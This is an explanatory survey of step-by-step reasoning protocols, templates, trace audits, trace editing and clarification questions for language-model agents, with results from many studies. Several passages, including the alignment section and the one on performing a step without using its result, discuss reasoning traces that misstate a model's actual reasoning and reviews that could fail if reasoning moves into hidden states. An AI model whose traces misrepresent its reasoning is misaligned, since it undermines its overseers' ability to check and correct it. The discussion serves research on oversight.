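# Step-by-step reasoning protocols for language models and the checks run at each step

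## What reasoning protocols and step checks are

A reasoning protocol is a sequence of steps that a language model must carry out before it answers or acts. It can be a simple instruction to work through a problem before giving the answer, or a detailed procedure, such as asking the user for any missing date, listing the available flights, writing the best case against the preferred one, and only then booking. A runtime check tests, while the model is still working, whether a stated condition holds. Developers use both because language models often produce fluent work with a mistake in the middle, and a mistake is easier to deal with before the model has built on it.

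A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing down an intermediate result can therefore help, because the model can use it when computing the probabilities for every later token. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning trace. The trace includes any tool calls, which are requests to run a search, a calculator or some other program.

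### From prompted steps to reasoning models

According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had models write out intermediate computations, which they named "scratchpads", before the better-known method, chain-of-thought prompting, appeared. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems into the prompt, each with its working, for the model to imitate. One asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, but theirs first worked out that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

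Small models did not benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, and some got worse. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on the same problems, and Wei and colleagues found that models of that size tended to write fluent but illogical reasoning. They also read 50 traces in which the larger LaMDA had reached a wrong answer. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right except for an arithmetic slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. A check on each step might catch those errors. In the other 54%, the model had misunderstood the problem or reasoned incoherently, and checking the arithmetic would have helped little.

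*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes two refinements that soon followed. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped even without solved examples, and sampling several traces and keeping the most common answer helped further. Developers then moved the technique from the prompt into training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the kinds of trace that scored well more likely. A model trained this way to write a long trace before it answers is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first in wide use. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the flagship models of three leading developers reasoned by default and no longer accepted requests to switch it off. A protocol now mostly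 guides a model that would have reasoned anyway.

### Invariants, contracts and checkers

The prompts, templates, control code and checks that surround a model and direct its work make up its scaffold. Much of the vocabulary for the checks comes from program verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Take a two-line program that adds up the numbers in a list `a`:

```
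s, i = 0, 0
while i < len(a): s, i = s + a[i], i + 1
```

The loop's invariant is that `s` equals the sum of the first `i` numbers. This is true at the start, when both are zero. Each pass adds the next number to `s` and increases `i` by one, so if the invariant is true before a pass, it is also true after it. When the loop stops, `i` has reached the end of the list, so `s` is the total. This proves the result for every possible list without running the program.

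Nobody has a proof of that kind for what a language model will write next, but a developer can still choose an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of a run, and test it during the run. For the agent that books flights (an agent is a model that takes actions through tools), one invariant is that the money committed never exceeds the user's limit. A contract covers a single step and states what that step's output must satisfy before the next step may use it. For example, the search step might have to return a price, a departure time and a baggage allowance for every flight it lists.

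The checker is whatever carries out the test. Ordinary code can compare a price with a limit. A logic solver, which decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true together, can test a timetable for clashes. A trained scoring model or a second language model is needed to judge whether a flight suits what the traveller said about hating early mornings, and these models make mistakes. A checker raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct step.

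*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives a small working example using a puzzle whose validator requires each step to "fill exactly one empty cell". When the model writes a marker that signals backtracking, the surrounding program cuts the text back to an earlier step, removing the failed branch from the model's context. The program then inserts a short note with the validator's reason, the first move the model tried from that point, and the move that finally failed. The model continues from this note.

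### Text, computation and action

A scaffold can constrain the text a model writes and the actions it takes. People can easily mistake constraints on the text for constraints on the computation that produces it.

Asking a model for a direct answer does not always produce one. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to give only the final answer and to show no working under any circumstances, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the reply themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. The choice between requested and forced answers as a baseline affects how much a protocol appears to help. The most accurate model they tested, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 percentage points from step-by-step prompting on competition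 mathematics compared with requested direct answers, and 16.0 points compared with forced ones. The gain over requested answers was smaller because those answers already included much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

It is less clear how the written steps relate to the model's computation. Wei and colleagues had the larger LaMDA write a row of dots in place of its working, so that it produced extra tokens with no content. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 6.4%, against 6.5% with no working and 14.3% with real working. Putting the working after the answer did not help either. So the content of the steps affected the answer. But the same researchers left open what computation supports an answer, and some of it need not appear in the text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that reasons in hidden states, the internal numbers it passes from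 one step to the next, without writing anything. In 32% of cases that model settled on one answer and then switched to another, which a check that reads text could not have detected.

A model can therefore follow a protocol that requires objections to a draft without those objections influencing its answer. There is good evidence that reasoning traces can be inaccurate accounts of the model's actual reasoning.

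Actions are the easiest of the three to constrain. The agent's request to buy a ticket is only text until the scaffold's code carries it out, and code that refuses every payment above the limit will refuse an overpriced ticket whatever the model wrote or computed beforehand. But the limit won't stop the agent from buying a fairly priced ticket to the wrong city unless the code also checks the destination.

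### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent of one another, the chance of a flawless run is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If we also assume that errors are never repaired, 37% is the share of tasks completed correctly as well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the well-known version of this calculation to Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that models that write one token at a time must fail on long outputs.

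Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the sum around and ask how long a task can be before success drops to a given level. With accuracy *p* per step and a required success rate *s*, the answer is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and at 99.9% that rises to about 693 steps. An improvement that would barely show on a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a check could help. A check that catches and repairs half of all errors raises the effective accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, and the 100-step task then succeeds 61% of the time. If the check catches and repairs nine in ten errors, the success rate rises to 90%. These are best-case figures because they leave out false alarms and assume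 that every repair works.

Both assumptions fail in practice. Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a task much like the loop above. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many short words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model answering without written reasoning had made an error in more than half its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, partly because errors already in the conversation led to more errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models with their reasoning mode on.

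The assumption that errors are never repaired also fails, and this is probably the more important failure for today's reasoning models. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a method for scoring the steps of a trace on the principle that one wrong step invalidates every step after it. The paper acknowledges that this principle doesn't hold when a model can backtrack, since a trace may then contain errors and still end correctly. In the hidden-state model of *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, runs in which the model changed its answer were 34% more accurate than runs in which it didn't, though the change led to the correct answer only 52% of the time. Repair is therefore common but unreliable, and a checker that halts a run at the first wrong step will halt some runs that would have recovered.

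Steps also differ in how much risk they carry. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these tokens determine whether a long output succeeds. Their paper draws on existing findings and reports no new experiments, so the pattern of decay it predicts remains a hypothesis. If it is right, checks are useful only at a few consequential decisions.

A related dispute is whether the risk of failure changes as a task proceeds. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant rate of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. Ord gave up this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. For every model, the fitted failure rate fell as the task went on. For a task one tenth as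 long as those an agent completes half the time, the constant rate predicts 93% success, while a curve with the shape Hamilton typically found predicts about 84%.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot reveal how risk changes within a task. In a made-up example, half of all tasks are so easy that the agent never errs, and the other half have a constant 2% risk of failure at each step. The average risk at the first step is 1%. By the hundredth, most runs on hard tasks have already failed, so the remaining runs are mainly on easy tasks and their average risk is about 0.24%, even though the risk within each task has not changed.

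Zhao also ran four experiments on steps within a task. In all of them, two open reasoning models did worse on the same opening steps when the prompt asked for twice as many steps in total. The longer lists in the bigger task's prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A figure like 99% per step, measured on short tasks, may not hold for long ones.

### Why alignment researchers care

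Seth Herd spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks and now works on AI alignment as a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He doubts that long tasks mainly require better accuracy on each step. He points out that people make plenty of mistakes but still finish long projects because they notice the mistakes and go back. He wants agents to have the same habits, which he thinks could also help keep an agent's goals in line with what people want.

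He calls the approach "System 2 alignment", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. It has three parts. Deliberation means working through a question at length and comparing different lines of thought. Review means examining a proposed action, or a proposed change to the agent's goals or memory, before it takes effect. Thought management means asking whether the current line of thought is worth pursuing.

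Herd's argument is largely about incentives. He expects developers to build these functions for commercial reasons, since deliberation produces better answers, review keeps an agent from wasting a customer's money, and thought management saves computing costs. Once the functions exist, developers can apply different criteria with little extra work. For example, a review used to check whether the user would dislike a purchase can also be used to check whether a new subgoal conflicts with the user's instructions. OpenAI had already done something similar in December 2024 with "deliberative alignment", which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Herd regards that as control over a model's behaviour, which he distinguishes from aligning the goals of an autonomous agent. He also doubts that an agent should review itself, because anyone asked "do you really want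 to do this?" about their own plan tends to say yes. He thinks a different model, or a fresh copy that has seen less of the conversation, would be a better reviewer.

The weak point is that a reviewer learns about the agent's reasoning only as far as the trace reflects it. Herd offers a partial answer, which is that a fresh copy can judge a proposed action without trusting the trace, and may understand a trace that people find obscure. But he also worries that heavy reinforcement learning could push the useful reasoning into hidden states, which would make it very hard to tell whether the review was working or only seemed to be. A misleading trace is more dangerous when reviewing beliefs and subgoals than when reviewing actions, because the reviewer can inspect an action directly but has much less evidence about beliefs and subgoals outside the trace.

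In a follow-up of 12 February 2026, Herd argued that language models still lag behind people in noticing their own errors, and that closing the gap would help alignment while also making the systems more capable. He does not claim to know whether the approach will work on very capable agents, and his case is a forecast with no experiment behind it. But experiments can measure two things his case depends on: whether prescribed steps make a model more accurate than reasoning in its own way, and whether checks on those steps add any benefit once false alarms are counted. The developer of the flight-booking agent needs to know both just as much.

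## Writing the steps and making the model follow them

Developers can impose reasoning steps on a model more or less strictly. The loosest way is to put an instruction in the prompt. A template is stricter because it has a field for each step's result, which makes a missing result easy to see. Developers who can train the model can teach it a restricted notation, in which each step has a name, inputs and outputs that a program can read. The strictest way is to edit the trace during generation, replacing text that breaks a rule before the model continues.

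Instructions and templates are easy to write and work with any model. A learned notation requires access to the model's parameters. Editing a trace requires control over the software that picks each token, which a developer normally has only when running an open-weight model.

### From an instruction to a template

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a study from Meta, asked agents whether two patches (changes to existing code) would give the same results on a project's tests. The agents could read and search the code but could not run it. In one case, two patches for Django, a web framework written in Python, each print the last two digits of a year. Reduced to the part that differs, they are:

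```
Patch 1:  format(year, "04d")[-2:]
Patch 2:  '%02d' % (year % 100)
```

Written as an instruction, the task is short:

```
Would these two patches pass and fail the same tests?
Think it through step by step, then answer YES or NO.
```

A template for the same task, shortened and adapted from the kind Ugare and Chandra used, sets out what the agent has to write down before it answers:

```
Patch 1 changes: [file, line, what is different]
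Patch 2 changes: [file, line, what is different]
For each function that either patch calls:
    Defined at: [file and line]
    Accepts and returns: [as read from that definition]
For each test that reaches the changed code:
    Patch 1: [PASS/FAIL] because [calls followed, in order]
    Patch 2: [PASS/FAIL] because [calls followed, in order]
Same result on every test? [YES/NO]
If NO, one test that differs: [name]
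```

With an ordinary prompt, the agent assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function. Both patches would then print 76 for the year 476, so the agent answered that they were equivalent. With a template, the agent searched for the definition and found that the file has its own `format` function, which expects a date and fails on a plain number. The first patch therefore crashes and the second works.

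Ugare and Chandra tested their template on 170 pairs of patches, chosen because they were hard to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, judged 78.2% of them correctly with an ordinary prompt and 88.8% with the template. It took 10 steps per pair with the ordinary prompt and 28 with the template. Part of the gain may therefore come from reading more code, and the experiment did not include an agent that worked equally long without the template.

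The template also improved accuracy unevenly, from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on pairs that differed. The smaller gain matters to anyone using the agent to approve patches, because for them overlooking a difference is the more serious mistake.

Results on other tasks depended on the model. When the agents compared 200 randomly sampled patches with known correct ones, the template raised Opus's score from 87.0% to 93.0% and that of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 84.5% to 91.5%. On 15 questions about how code behaves, Opus improved from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet only from 84.2% to 84.8%. Ugare and Chandra suggest that the benefit may level off when a model is already strong at the task. That does not explain their results on locating bugs, where Sonnet started lower than Opus and still did not improve. With the template, Opus included all the faulty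 code in its top five guesses for 47.8% of 90 bugs, up from 43.3%, while Sonnet fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

A template makes a missing step visible, but a model can still fill in a step with a guess. In the paper's error analysis, some agents assumed what a function did without following the calls, although the template required it, and some guessed from a function's name when they could not find its source code. Another agent carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found, and gave a confident wrong answer. These errors contradict the abstract's claim that with the template an agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims".

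The idea has since spread to agents that repair code. DeskCheck, the scaffold in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), makes these agents trace a program's execution paths, on the grounds that a test that reproduces a complicated bug may capture only its symptoms.

### Fixed order or free choice

Both prompts above fix the order of the work. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, compared a fixed order with one that the model chooses. For the fixed order, they used Kramer and Baumann's eight-step prompt, which runs from restating the problem to verifying the solution. On 50 mathematics problems, it raised the scores of Llama 3.3 70B from 52.8% to 66.0% and Qwen2.5 32B from 79.6% to 82.0%. Two smaller models each scored 1.8 percentage points lower with it, which is less than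 one problem in 50, so the eight steps made essentially no difference for them.

The alternative gave each model four "cognitive tools" that it could call at any point. One breaks down the question, one recalls similar solved problems, one checks the current answer for flaws, and one looks for the step where the reasoning went wrong and suggests another route. Each call runs the same model again with a prompt specific to that tool and only the inputs the tool needs. All four models scored higher with these tools than with the fixed list, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 80.0%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved from 26.7% to 43.3%, the equivalent of five more problems. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 44.6%.

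It is hard to tell which change helped. The tools let the model choose the order of operations and gave each operation a clean context, and Ebouky and colleagues also let it write code, which the plain prompt did not mention. The models that improved also lacked built-in reasoning. The gain may not carry over to current reasoning models, which already re-examine their answers and backtrack without a tool.

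Some protocols also assign steps to a person. *Governing Reflective Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Architect's Pen, in which the person frames the problem, the model puts it into words, and the person then looks for counter-evidence and revises. There is no trial data, but the paper lists six hypotheses and proposes an experiment in which people alternate between the Architect's Pen and an ordinary chat. It also warns that users may give superficial answers just to satisfy the reflection prompts.

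### A matrix of candidates and evidence

A template can prescribe how the model reaches its conclusion as well as what it writes down. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such a protocol for diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine. The model receives a case description and ten options, of which one or more are correct. It must draw up a matrix with a row for each candidate and a column for each piece of evidence, and mark every cell "support", "oppose" or "irrelevant". A candidate survives if the key evidence supports it and more evidence supports than opposes it. If fewer than half the candidates fail, the model must re-examine the evidence. It then gives the best-supported survivors on a single line in a fixed format. The prompt also supplies textbook knowledge and prescribes a chain of medical reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis.

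The table shows results on 200 cases, averaged over three runs. The score is the number of options in both the model's answer and the experts' answer, divided by the number in either, so 1 means complete agreement.

| Model | Cases with a usable answer, no protocol | Score, no protocol | Score, full protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.5% | 0.289 | 0.556 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 0.496 | 0.576 |
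| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0.551 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.5% | 0.481 | 0.365 |

The protocol nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score. Without it, the model often ran out of tokens while reasoning and never gave an answer, and the whole gain came from those cases. On the 43 cases the model had answered every time without the protocol, its score fell from 0.866 to 0.781.

The model also had a higher token limit with the protocol (32,768) than without it (8,192). Liu and colleagues had not kept token counts, so they used running times to identify protocol runs that must have fitted within the smaller limit. The gain persisted in those runs, although the strictest version of this test leaves only 17 cases.

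Kimi K3's average score ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 between runs without the protocol, but hardly varied with it. Three runs are too few to establish that the average improved, given how much it varied without the protocol. A majority vote over the three runs without the protocol scored 0.631, which was better than the protocol's result. The two Qwen models, which had no trouble producing answers, scored lower with the protocol.

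Liu and colleagues conclude that the protocol is worth using when a model's output is unreliable or when someone needs a record of why each candidate failed. They also adapted the matrix to mathematics problems with false statements planted among the premises. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 89.8% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the true ones. On problems the model could solve without false premises, adding them lowered its accuracy to 94.7%, and the check raised it to 99.6%. The matrix helped more here than in diagnosis, perhaps because it gave the model something definite to look for.

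### A notation learned in training

A program cannot easily tell whether a paragraph of reasoning has covered every rule it should. It can if the model writes in a notation made for the purpose. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write its reasoning as a series of named steps that look like Python but do not run. One of their tasks gives the model a patient's notes and a list of rules that each add points to a medical score. A made-up trace in this style might read:

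```
analyze_input(note)              -> [over 65, diabetic, past stroke]
get_data(note, "age")            -> 71
evaluate_rule("over 65", 71)     -> 1
get_data(note, "diabetes")       -> no
evaluate_rule("diabetic", no)    -> 0
sum_rules([1, 0])                -> 1
```

The first line lists three rules, but the model evaluates only two of them in the trace. A few lines of code can count the rules in each and report that the model never looked for a past stroke. Leng and colleagues call such a test an audit.

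They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate traces in this notation, most of them written by larger Claude models. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct notation. They trained a second copy the same way, but with ordinary free-form reasoning. The model with the notation was more accurate on the rule-based scores (43.2% against 38.4%) and on medical formulas (83.6% against 75.9%). It did worse on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). Over all ten benchmarks, the two models were almost level, at 59.9% with the notation and 59.1% without it.

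The audits found traces that were likely to end in a wrong answer. In 14.0% of traces on the rule-based task, the number of evaluations did not match the number of rules, and only 21% of those traces reached the right answer, compared with 47% of the rest. Errors in adding up the points were more common, at 20.3% of traces, with a similar loss of accuracy. On the formula task, about half the traces failed an exact arithmetic check, but this made no difference to accuracy. The benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so many of those failures were probably harmless rounding.

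Hand-written audits require someone to think of each possible flaw, so Leng and colleagues also tried a statistical audit that estimates, from the order of the step names alone, how typical a trace is for the task. On the formula task, 97% of the most typical third of traces were right, compared with 72% of the least typical third. The method was less reliable when the researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use the notation instead of training a model in it. On the rule-based task, Claude's more typical traces were, if anything, more often wrong.

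Knowing which traces are suspect does not necessarily help to fix them. Leng and colleagues had the model make extra attempts at the problems with the least typical traces, but it did not do significantly better than when it answered every problem once. They suspect that the flagged problems were too hard for the model. If so, skipping a rule would partly be a sign of a hard problem and not always the cause of the wrong answer.

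### Editing the trace as the model writes it

*Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) describes a program that edits a model's reasoning trace while the model is still generating it, whereas an audit reads the finished trace. The model continues from the edited text as though it had written that text itself. An expert writes the program's rules, each with a pattern to watch for and a set of permitted edits. The program can replace a faulty passage with an approved one, go back a little way and choose among alternative continuations, or insert a statement that the procedure requires.

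They tested this on sudden hearing loss. When the cause lies in the inner ear or the nerve, the patient needs steroids quickly. When something is blocking the sound (conductive loss), steroids are the wrong treatment. Tuning-fork tests help to tell the two apart. If the fork sounds louder in the good ear, for example, the bad ear's loss is probably not conductive, and one rule forbids the model from concluding that it is. The test set had 1,000 computer-generated cases of each kind, and the model was Meditron3-8B, a small open model for medicine. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia report the share of acceptable answers for each kind of case. Converted into how often the model recommended steroids, their results are:

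| Method | Steroids recommended when needed | Steroids recommended when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5% | 98.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 41.1% |
| Reasoning with edits | 83.5% | 22.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning made the model less likely to recommend steroids to any patient, but it still recommended them more often to patients who did not need them than to those who did. The recommendations tracked the diagnosis only with the edits, and no single kind of edit was enough. On the cases that needed steroids, rejecting faulty continuations reached about 40%, and replacing and inserting text reached 33.7%. Combining the edits required about 17 per case and took 2.8 times as long as step-by-step reasoning.

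The improvement on both kinds of case suggests that the rules did not merely push the model towards steroids. But the rules contain a good deal of medical knowledge. They specify how to interpret the tuning-fork tests, and one adds a statement that the condition requires urgent treatment. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia list no comparison in which the prompt just includes those rules, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from editing the trace and how much from supplying the right interpretation. The evidence is also limited to one small model, one pair of conditions and one yes-or-no outcome. For a developer, the larger obstacle may be that someone has to write and maintain such rules for every procedure.

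### Whether models follow the steps

Prompts and templates rely on adherence, the degree to which the model follows the protocol. Adherence inside reasoning traces can be very poor. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one instruction about form. The models had to use a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a set phrase, use only capital letters, avoid commas, or write in JSON, a standard data format. On average, they obeyed 57.3% of the time when the instruction applied to the final answer, but only 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning trace. The best model obeyed 25.0% of the time in its reasoning trace.

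No model produced a reasoning trace in JSON or in capitals, even though GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its final answers when asked to. Some of the apparent successes with word limits may have been luck, because Kwon and colleagues set each limit so that about a fifth of the model's traces would have met it without any instruction. Language was the exception, as DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language the prompt specified.

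Asking the models to reconsider over several turns did not easily solve the problem. Further training on examples of reasoning that followed instructions raised the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's score from 11% to 27%. The models tested date from 2025, and the test left out the main commercial ones because their developers did not provide full reasoning traces. Models follow instructions more reliably in the final answer or a tool call, so the steps and any fields that a program has to read belong there. Depending on the layout of the preceding reasoning is risky.

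Moving the fields to the final answer does not guarantee that the model will follow the instructions either. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning before answering can make the answer follow the instructions less closely. When the models reasoned first, they paid less attention to the constraints in the prompt. One remedy that worked well was training a classifier to decide which requests were worth reasoning about.

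Models seem to follow substantive steps, such as "evaluate every rule", more often than formatting instructions about capital letters and commas. The notation that Leng and colleagues designed allows a direct measure of adherence, which is whether the rules and evaluations in a trace match. A model trained for the task failed this check in 14.0% of traces, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the notation only from its prompt, failed it in 15.8%. Liu and colleagues examined traces from 539 insomnia cases and found that 93.5% compared the candidates one by one, as their protocol demands. Only 42.3% cited the key decision rules that the prompt supplied, and 41.0% cited the diagnostic standards. These models mostly followed the outline of the procedure but were less reliable about its details, so checks on the details are the most useful to a developer.

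### Performing a step without using its result

Adherence concerns whether a model performs a step, meaning that the required text appears in the trace. A model can perform a step without using it, in which case a different result at that step would not have changed the answer. Checking that a field is filled cannot show whether the model used the step.

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia saw this when they read the 26 cases in which their edits had spoiled a correct answer. In the original traces, the model had often settled on a diagnosis before discussing the tuning-fork tests, then mentioned them to justify it. The traces included all the required findings, but too late to inform the diagnosis. Their rules did forbid early conclusions, and a rule about order can catch this failure, but not when the model has settled on an answer before writing anything.

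The opposite problem occurs when something influences the answer but never appears in the trace. According to Leng and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues found that models' step-by-step explanations sometimes omitted the biases that had shaped their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues titled their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia cite other work from that year in which explanations of answers to ordinary, unmanipulated questions frequently did not match the model's internal computation. In their comparison of methods, they say that editing the trace only partially helps against unfaithful reasoning.

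To find out whether a model uses a step, someone has to change the step's result and see whether the model then acts differently. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) applies this test to coding agents. The researchers split an agent's reasoning into single claims and check each against the evidence. One agent followed a sensible workflow but submitted a faulty patch after writing that the existing code handled every e-mail field in a numbered series, when it handled only the first two. To test whether such a false claim is connected to the fault, the researchers replay the run, correct the claim just before the agent submits, and see whether the agent repairs the patch. This is too much work to do on every run, but a developer could do it on a sample before deciding which of a protocol's fields to check.

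A simpler solution for some steps is to have code carry the result forward. If the flight-booking agent has to look up a baggage allowance, the scaffold can copy the allowance from the search result straight into the booking request, so the model can't leave it out. This works for facts and numbers, but not for a step such as "consider the strongest objection", which only affects the model's later judgement.

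### What strict formats cost

A model may lose accuracy even when it follows a format perfectly. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. The diagnosis experiments by Liu and colleagues give more detail because they added the parts of the protocol to Qwen3-4B separately, with the same token limit each time. The benchmark's two questions about each case are what the patient has ("syndrome") and how it arose ("pathogenesis").

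| Prompt for Qwen3-4B | Syndrome | Pathogenesis |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 0.487 | 0.471 |
| Fixed answer format only | 0.240 | 0.172 |
| Prescribed reasoning and knowledge | 0.388 | 0.319 |
| Prescribed reasoning, knowledge and format | 0.392 | 0.343 |
| Full protocol, including the matrix | 0.365 | 0.335 |

The fixed format, which tied the model to the listed candidates and a single-line answer, halved the syndrome score when Liu and colleagues used it alone. They attribute this to the model wavering between candidates instead of reasoning about the case. Adding the format did not lower the score when the prompt already prescribed the reasoning. The prescribed reasoning and supplied knowledge also lowered the score, even without the format or matrix. Removing the knowledge from the full protocol made no difference, so the prescribed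 reasoning more likely caused that drop.

The matrix is the most elaborate part of the protocol, but adding it to the other parts did not make the diagnosis more accurate. It does produce a record of why each candidate failed, and a developer who wants that record can include the matrix with little overhead.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the format alone had the opposite effect on the syndrome question, raising the score from 0.289 to 0.413 because the share of cases with a usable answer rose from 38.5% to 75.0%. A strict format can help a model that often fails to finish but hurt one that finishes without it, so it is worth measuring how often a model gives usable answers before imposing a format.

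Training can remove much of the performance loss from a strict format. The model that Leng and colleagues trained in their notation had to use it for every step, which is far stricter than formatting a single line at the end, yet on average it did no worse than its free-form counterpart. Most developers will not train their own model, so it is probably safer for them to let the model reason in its own words and require the strict format only for what the next step has to read. The flight-booking agent can reason about early mornings in any form, as long as its final request has the price, departure time and destination in the right fields.

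## Requiring clarification before the model answers

A template shows when a field is empty, but the model cannot fill the field by reasoning if only the user knows what belongs there. Suppose a traveller asks the flight-booking agent for "a ticket to Portland on Friday". There is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine, and the agent can book a flight to either without getting an error. A clarification step makes the agent resolve such ambiguities with the user before it acts.

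Developers can build the clarification step in three ways. With a mandatory question, the agent must ask the user something before every task. With a discretionary question, the model asks when it judges that it needs to, usually because the prompt invites questions or the scaffold includes a tool for sending them. With a test-triggered question, a separate program, rather than the model doing the task, determines whether to ask. The program has a model write out several readings of the request, groups the readings that would lead to the same action, and asks the user if more than one group remains. The Portland request would produce two groups, and a request that gave the airport's code would produce only one.

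### When a question is worth its cost

Asking pays when

*p* × *g* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the request contains an ambiguity that changes what the agent ought to do, *g* is the average gain from resolving it, and *c* is the loss from asking. According to *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long office and programming tasks, that loss includes the interruption to the user, the delay while waiting for a reply, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much.

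Some invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose one request in ten has an ambiguous destination, the agent guesses right half the time, and a wrong ticket costs $200. Resolving an ambiguity then saves $100 on average, so a question about the destination is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10. If answering takes $2 of the traveller's time, the agent should ask. Now suppose half of all requests leave open whether the traveller wants an aisle seat, and the wrong seat is a $2 annoyance. If the agent again guesses right half the time, a question about the seat is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. That is less than the $2 of time, so the agent should just pick a seat, even though the seat is ambiguous five times as often as the destination.

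With the same numbers, asking a mandatory question about the destination costs $200 over 100 requests and saves $1,000, a net gain of $800. A perfect test that triggers the question only for the ten ambiguous requests gains $980, which is not much better. But if only one request in a hundred is ambiguous, the mandatory question loses $100, while the perfect test still gains $98.

All this assumes that the question addresses the ambiguity and that the agent uses the answer. If only one question in four helps, the destination question is worth $2.50, barely more than it costs. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as "residual query value", which is the result the agent can expect if it asks about a particular point, minus the result it can expect if it carries on as it otherwise would, possibly asking questions of its own. Both results already include any cost of asking,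 so the agent should ask only when the difference is above zero. In the paper's example, two flights belong to the same airline but arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to be there settles the choice, while asking which airline they prefer reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose.

### An experiment with paired tasks

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do when a data-science task has more than one reasonable reading. The agent receives a dataset and a description, trains a predictive model, and submits its predictions for scoring. Each task has a clear version and an ambiguous one, both scored the same way.

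In 51 of the pairs, the ambiguity is about which column to predict. In one clear task, the agent must predict `count`, the number of bicycles rented each hour. In the ambiguous version, that column is called `val_1`, a decoy called `val_2` sits beside it, and the agent is told only to predict the "value". The decoy contains the same numbers in a different order, and in most tasks it is about as easy to predict. The researchers checked whether statistical tests or language models could pick out the true column, and none did clearly better than chance. In the other 61 pairs, the column is clear, but the ambiguous description leaves out how the predictions will be scored, so the agent cannot be sure, for example, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

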